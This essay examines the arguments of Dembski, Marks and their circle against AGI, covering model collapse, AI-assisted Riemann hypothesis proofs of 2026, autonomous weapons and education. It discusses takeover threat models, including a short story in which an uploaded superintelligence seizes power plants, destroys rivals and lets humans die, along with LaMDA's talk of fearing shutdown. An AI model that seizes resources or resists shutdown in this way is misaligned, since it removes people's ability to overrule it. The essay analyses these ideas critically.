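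Language models do contain some averaging, and their last step partly fits Dembski's description. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Because the probabilities add up to one, the possible sets of probabilities form a simplex, the shape Dembski mentions. The model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which Dembski's essay puts at about 10^90. This shows that finite dimensions don't confine a model to what people have already written, though it doesn't show that a model will find good sequences, since almost all of them are gibberish.

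For evidence, Dembski quotes *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared and quality fell, an effect they called model collapse. Part of the cause is sampling. If a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand sentences will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact cannot recover it.

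This happens when new output replaces the old data. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of the original data left only minor damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse. They proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.65 times its starting value if the data accumulate. The original human data still matter here, but people don't have to keep supplying more.

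Models can even improve by training on their own output if something separates the good output from the bad. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers had a model attempt mathematics and coding problems and rewarded it for correct results, without giving it human solutions to copy. The model's score on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. People had written the problems and most of the model's earlier training text, but the new information came from an automatic check. So a fairly simple program can do the job Dembski reserves for people, as long as it can recognize a right answer. No program can yet do that reliably for many kinds of human work, such as judging whether a business plan is wise.

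Dembski accepts that people need oracles too. He compares people to radios, which play a symphony without composing it. He also says that quantum indeterminacy cannot rule out information from "transcendent sources". One of his examples is the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who was stepping onto an omnibus when he suddenly saw the answer to a problem he had not been thinking about.

The fact that physics cannot rule something out is not evidence that it happens. Computer chips also obey quantum mechanics, so they would be open to the same influence. Dembski argues that in a purely mechanistic world all information would be internal. That might be true of the universe as a whole, but a person in it receives information from outside by seeing, hearing and talking to other people. Poincaré had also worked hard on the subject before his trip, and he attributed such insights to unconscious work.

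### The AI proofs of 2026

The events of autumn 2026 are especially relevant to Dembski's example because it comes from mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities of users and developers, certified that the proof was correct. Several independently written checkers had accepted it.

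Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, pointed out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge had guided Claude's work for months, and argued that current AI could not have done it alone. He also noted that the work relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of formalized mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, so the success may not carry over to them.

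But Claude supplied some of the ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement, where he says he steered the work to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. His example is a construction that the proof links into a chain. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

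An earlier result on the same subject came with less direct human guidance. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of a Claude agent's three and a half hours of work in August on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis concerns. Another Claude agent had written its instructions. The first agent found that the suggested approach did not work and reached a result by a different one. The resulting paper, by Claude (2026), includes a note that a human, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the wider investigation. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians examine the work, and Claude and another employee produced a version that passed a Lean check.

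OpenAI's model had even less help. In October the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems given to the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had mostly worked from a single prompt. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). The model made publishable progress on only about one problem in eleven, but nobody gave it new insights as it worked.

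These results refute Dembski's claim that networks cannot produce anything fundamentally new, at least in any ordinary sense of "new". He could reply that the ingredients were already in the training data, but human mathematicians also work with inherited ingredients. Poincaré, for example, realized on the omnibus that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, which others had developed.

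Marks seems to have an easier way out, because he classes all mathematical proofs as algorithmic. Checking a proof is certainly algorithmic, and finding one is too in principle, since a program could list every possible proof in order of length and check each in turn. But that would take hopelessly long, so finding a hard proof requires good ideas about where to look. People call mathematicians creative for having such ideas. If Claude's ideas also count as creative, then creativity is computable. Otherwise, Marks needs to say what the mathematicians' ideas have that Claude's lack, and he can't get that from the Lovelace test.

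Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes another skeptic, a fellow researcher who told him within a week of the proof that AI is not creative because it has never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that a question takes years to gain such prestige, and the best models have been capable of independent research for less than a year, so they could not have met this standard yet. Still, choosing good questions is a large part of mathematics, and the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about whether AI can do it, because people chose most of the problems.

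The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp and share. A computer check gives them a reason to believe a theorem without showing them why it is true. Alpöge's proof is open to this complaint because he released it without a readable paper. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.

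Mathematicians have begun to work out what is in the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check of the Lean code and, with help from several AI models, started a human-readable account. His 265-page draft of November 22 still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. The account is far from finished, but it suggests that the proof contains ideas people can learn.

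De Toffoli and Duede are concerned with whether people understand the proof, while Marks denies that Claude does. Claude's work is good evidence of understanding if that means using concepts correctly and noticing when an approach fails. But no proof could settle whether Claude has a conscious grasp of the subject, which is what Searle took understanding to mean. Nor could a proof settle whether Claude is sentient, because Lean checks only the steps and would accept the same proof whether or not its author felt anything.

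## What the group says about AI risk, and how others have responded

Dembski and Marks think nobody can build a machine that generally surpasses people, so they see the danger in what people will do with ordinary AI. People who fear an AI takeover, by contrast, usually imagine a machine that pursues some goal too capably for anyone to stop it. In *Debunking the Hype of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a Mind Matters News podcast with Michael Egnor, Dembski said he did not expect machines to become conscious or rule us, and that any overlords would be "people pulling strings".

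But a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. A chess program can trap its opponent's king without feeling anything. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the best-known AI safety researchers, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if a program's code will lead it to destroy humanity, learning that the program is also conscious does not change that prediction.

A machine doesn't have to match people at everything, as Dembski's definition of AGI requires, to be dangerous. One that was bad at plumbing and poetry might still break into computers faster than anyone could defend them. Dembski's own essay on AGI discusses the DAO, an investment fund whose software was not intelligent at all. It ran on smart contracts, programs that move cryptocurrency automatically when set conditions are met. In 2016 a hacker exploited a flaw to take 3.6 million ether, then worth about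 $50 million. Most users of the Ethereum network later agreed to alter its ledger so that investors could recover their money. Dembski uses the case to argue that people must be able to overrule their machines. Ensuring that they can is also a central aim of AI safety research.

### The AGI idol

Dembski's main charge against AGI is that it is an idol, meaning a lesser thing that people revere at the expense of a greater one. He takes the idea from Isaiah, where a man fells a tree, burns part of it to cook his dinner and carves the rest into a god. Dembski argues that people who worship AGI make the same mistake, because they bow to something they made themselves and come to see themselves as machines. He compares them to the builders of the Tower of Babel, who should have noticed that there was always higher to go, however high they built.

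Dembski says his essay is mainly philosophy and science, but Evolution News, the institute's intelligent-design site, ran it as a series that ended with a call to destroy the idol. Mind Matters News' *William Dembski* (2024) quotes from the last part, where he calls Kurzweil and OpenAI's Sam Altman "high priests" who gain status from the mere promise of AGI. Mind Matters News had made a similar charge in *The Idol with Feet of Silicon* (2019) against a church of AI that promised immortality through uploading.

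Some people in the industry do talk about AGI in religious terms. Dembski quotes Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" and cites a report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" But many who expect AGI dread it, as Bill Joy did after his talk with Kurzweil, so it is odd to call them worshippers. Believing that minds are computations needn't lower anyone's opinion of people either, just as cardiologists can believe the heart is a pump without thinking less of their patients.

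Dembski says an idol's power comes from people's faith in it, so his charge of idolatry could hold whether or not AGI is possible. But he also calls AGI a fraud, and that claim depends on his arguments that nobody can build it. He asks what would follow if somebody did, and answers only that there is no evidence for taking the possibility seriously.

Kurzweil hopes to live forever as an upload, but Dembski also argues that the idol could not make this possible. A computer in a finite universe has finitely many possible states, so an endless digital life would have to repeat itself. That is correct, but it would take a long time to matter. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations so far, and Dembski's essay gives higher figures. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is a rough guess, Lloyd's figure is enough for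 more than 10^90 human lifetimes. Dembski says uploading would add "a few zeros" to the human lifespan, but by this estimate it could add more than ninety.

*Requiem for an Artificial Superintelligence*, a short story by Dembski (2026), imagines how such a life might go. Elliot Pryce, who has made a fortune from batteries and robots, uploads himself and seizes the world's power plants and data centers. He destroys every rival superintelligence, lets most of the remaining humans die of neglect, tires of every pleasure he can simulate, and finally shuts himself down. Before doing so, he considers creating an equal for company, but his simulations show that it might strike first.

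The story is fiction and doesn't show that Dembski has changed his mind about AGI. Still, AI safety researchers would recognize Pryce's reasons. He needs electricity and chips for whatever else he wants, and he attacks his rivals because they need the same things. A machine that had never been human could reason the same way. Dembski's villain, though, begins as a neglectful husband and father, so the story is still about a man who wanted too much power.

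### The forecast of faked AGI

Dembski's most definite prediction is that AI will never become AGI, but that people will use it to convince the public that it has. His example is a video, viewed more than 100 million times, of a computer-generated robot playing table tennis against a top human player. Dembski added that real robots could not play a decent game.

Companies sometimes stage demonstrations. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to follow live speech and movement, though staff had actually given it still images and typed prompts. But machines can later gain abilities that were once faked. In August 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people. It played at a decent amateur level, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

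The prediction is hard to test because it gives Dembski a reason to reject any evidence against it. If a company announced AGI, he could say it was the fake he had warned about. To make the prediction testable, he would have to say in advance what would change his mind. For example, he could let skeptics choose unfamiliar tasks and watch a machine attempt them without outside help.

He would also have to say what counts as human intervention, since he predicts that people will "always be behind the curtain". It would be fraud for someone to secretly type a machine's answers, but not for engineers to have openly trained it a year earlier, as people do with every AI system. The AI proofs of 2026 show that some achievements are easy to protect from fakery, because anyone can rerun the proof checker. Nobody can dismiss such a proof as a special effect, though on its own it is no evidence of AGI.

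### Work, education and control

Dembski's remedies are to put human company ahead of machines and to educate people well enough to stay in charge of the machines. He admires a Waldorf school in Silicon Valley, popular with technology executives, that keeps computers away from its pupils until about seventh grade. His favorite example of living well with machines is chess. The number of grandmasters has grown from about 80 in 1972 to close to 2,000 now, although a phone can beat any of them. Players use chess programs as tutors and still prefer to play each other.

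Chess is a good model for things people do for their own sake, because spectators care whether a person or a program is playing. It is a weaker model for work like tax preparation, because few taxpayers care whether a person or a program filled in their return.

Dembski is scathing about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. He describes the future it is meant for as "a vision of hell", in which people fill their days with video games and Netflix. He fears that badly educated people would become serfs, following instructions from devices programmed by "overlords". He points out that about 40 percent of Americans lived on farms in 1900 and about 1 percent do today, and that the rest found other work.

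That is fair evidence about machines that take over some tasks and leave others to people. It is much weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all paid work, so his case against basic income depends on his case against AGI. A basic income also doesn't stop anyone from working, since people keep it when they take a job. Even if new work always appears eventually, a driver who loses his job at fifty-five may not be able to wait for it or retrain.

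Gilder is more cheerful about the economics. COSM advertised its 2024 meeting, which he designed, with the claim that we live in an age of "superabundance rather than scarcity". The word "superabundance" comes from the economists Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, who measure prices by the hours a person must work to pay for something. Gilder wrote the foreword to their book, in which they find that most goods have become far cheaper by this measure. Dembski cites the same economists to make a darker point, that people sacrifice their time to their screens.

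Egnor denies that machines have minds, but he is gloomier about AI than either of them and fears it could be catastrophic. He told Dembski in the 2024 podcast that AI was like the printing press "magnified a million times", and that the press had led to the Thirty Years' War. He expects AI to spread mobs' ideas faster. When Dembski suggested that some pain might teach people to use AI better, Egnor wondered whether anybody would be left alive. Dembski said he was less pessimistic.

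### Marks on killer robots

Marks supports lethal AI weapons, which Russell has campaigned to ban. His short book *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020) argues that the United States should keep developing them because its rivals will do so anyway and superior technology wins wars. If machines have no minds, they can't turn on their makers out of ambition or resentment. Marks therefore treats the danger as an engineering problem, in which a weapon may do something its designers did not foresee.

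The 2022 paper on contingencies that he wrote with Dembski and Samuel Haug shows how hard that problem is. Every yes-or-no sensor added to a system doubles the number of situations it may have to handle. Ten sensors allow 1,024 situations and thirty allow more than a billion, too many to test them all. The paper describes a worst case. Many situations are alike, so engineers can test a sample, but in war the enemy will look for the situations they missed.

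Such failures have already come close to causing disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Weapons that choose their own targets are most useful where a person would be too slow or out of radio contact, so nobody could step in as Petrov did. Dembski's demand that people stay able to overrule machines is hard to reconcile with such weapons. He illustrates the demand with *Fail Safe*, a film in which an American pilot, under orders to let nothing dissuade him, bombs the Soviet Union by mistake.

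Marks's argument about rivals is stronger, because a country that gives up a decisive weapon alone may lose. But his opponents want a treaty that binds everyone. Such a treaty would depend on inspectors catching countries that cheat, which would be difficult because the same drone can fly with or without the software that lets it pick a target.

### Dembski's quarrel with Doug Smith

The sharpest public disagreement on Mind Matters has been about schools. Doug Smith, a software developer who writes about screen addiction, rejects language models entirely. Smith (2025) warned that they mislead students and adults, and quoted another contributor, Gary Smith, who argued that people who know the answer don't need a language model and people who don't know it can't trust the model's answer.

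Dembski replied in *Anti-AI Absolutism* (Mind Matters News, January 2026), which compared Smith's position to Prohibition. He called the dilemma too simple, arguing that people often recognize a right answer they could not have recalled, and that they can check other answers because the models now link to web pages. He is right that checking can be much easier than finding. For example, factoring 8,051 by hand takes much longer than confirming that it equals 83 times 97. But a beginner asking about a disputed point of history has no such test, and Smith is worried mostly about beginners.

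Dembski does not trust the models much. When he asked ChatGPT for the chapter titles of Smith's book, it got every title and the number of chapters wrong. He wants teachers to verify any course material a model generates, and students to do some of their work without AI. Within those limits, he hopes AI can give useful comments on students' writing, teach them to compose in several voices as Bach did, and help immigrants who want to lose their accents. He says the last two would probably need specialized programs, not chatbots.

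Dembski and Smith agree that nobody should become intimate with a chatbot, which Dembski calls "soul destroying". In Mind Matters News' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025), Dembski had already warned that treating AI as a mind leads to addiction and manipulation. He would let parents and teachers use extra software to block such conversations, whereas Smith thinks the technology itself is the problem.

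Neither has long-term evidence. Dembski admits this and expects schools now trying the technology to show soon who is right. Test scores may come quickly, but it could take years to notice if children are losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

Dembski also grants in the article that machines have passed the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, and tests that require working out what a pronoun refers to. He says both had seemed insurmountable, which might be a reason for him to be more careful about calling the next barrier permanent.

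### The debates at COSM

COSM has given the group opponents to argue with in person, including Kurzweil and Oren Etzioni in 2019. Etzioni is also a skeptic, but his doubts are about timing. In 2016 he asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, about two-thirds said in more than 25 years and a quarter said never. Etzioni took this as a reason not to worry yet. Faster progress could overturn that position, whereas Marks thinks no amount of progress would lead to superintelligence.

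The 2022 meeting covered AI sentience. Mind Matters News announced that the speakers would include Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had made headlines by claiming that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine relied heavily on conversations in which LaMDA's replies described feelings and a fear of being switched off. Marks disagreed, since he holds that computers cannot feel. LaMDA's replies were poor evidence of sentience, because a program trained on human writing will produce talk of fear whether or not it feels any. Lemoine's argument therefore fails, but its failure does not show that computers cannot feel.

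COSM scheduled two sessions on the same questions for November 18 to 20, 2026. The agenda for the panel on creativity listed Marks and three colleagues from the institute, with no outside critic. The other session, "What Makes a Mind?", set Jay Richards against Gaurav Suri, a visiting scientist at Stanford. Suri's book *The Emergent Mind*, written with the psychologist Jay McClelland, argues that thought arises from networks of simple units in brains and machines alike. Richards argues from free will, so the session was set to address the group's central disagreement with cognitive science.

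### Reviewers, critics and AI safety researchers

Much of the praise for the group's books comes from people who already agree with it. *Salvo* and the conservative magazine *The Federalist* both gave *Non-Computable You* friendly reviews, and *Salvo*'s reviewer had edited the book. Marks also has standing among engineers. In January 2026, he replied to an email about the lecturer program of the IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society by offering to give talks on AI.

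Dembski's best-known critics have written mainly about evolution. The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit and the biologist Wesley Elsberry published a long attack on "complex specified information", the quantity Dembski uses to detect design. If they are right, he cannot use it to show that a cell had a designer, but this has no bearing on whether a computer can understand Chinese. The objections to his averaging over all possible problems do apply to AI.

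AI safety researchers have mostly ignored the group. Its association with intelligent design probably puts some of them off, and others may feel they have already answered the claim that human-level AI is impossible. Russell responded to that claim in *Human Compatible* without discussing Dembski's or Marks's version. Olle Häggström has written about AI risk for more than a decade and knows Dembski's mathematics well, but his detailed criticism of it was about biology. COSM's 2026 agenda, however, included Josh Achiam, who worked on safety at OpenAI, then became its chief futurist, and has since left. His session was a fireside chat with another OpenAI veteran about whether AI would boom or bust.
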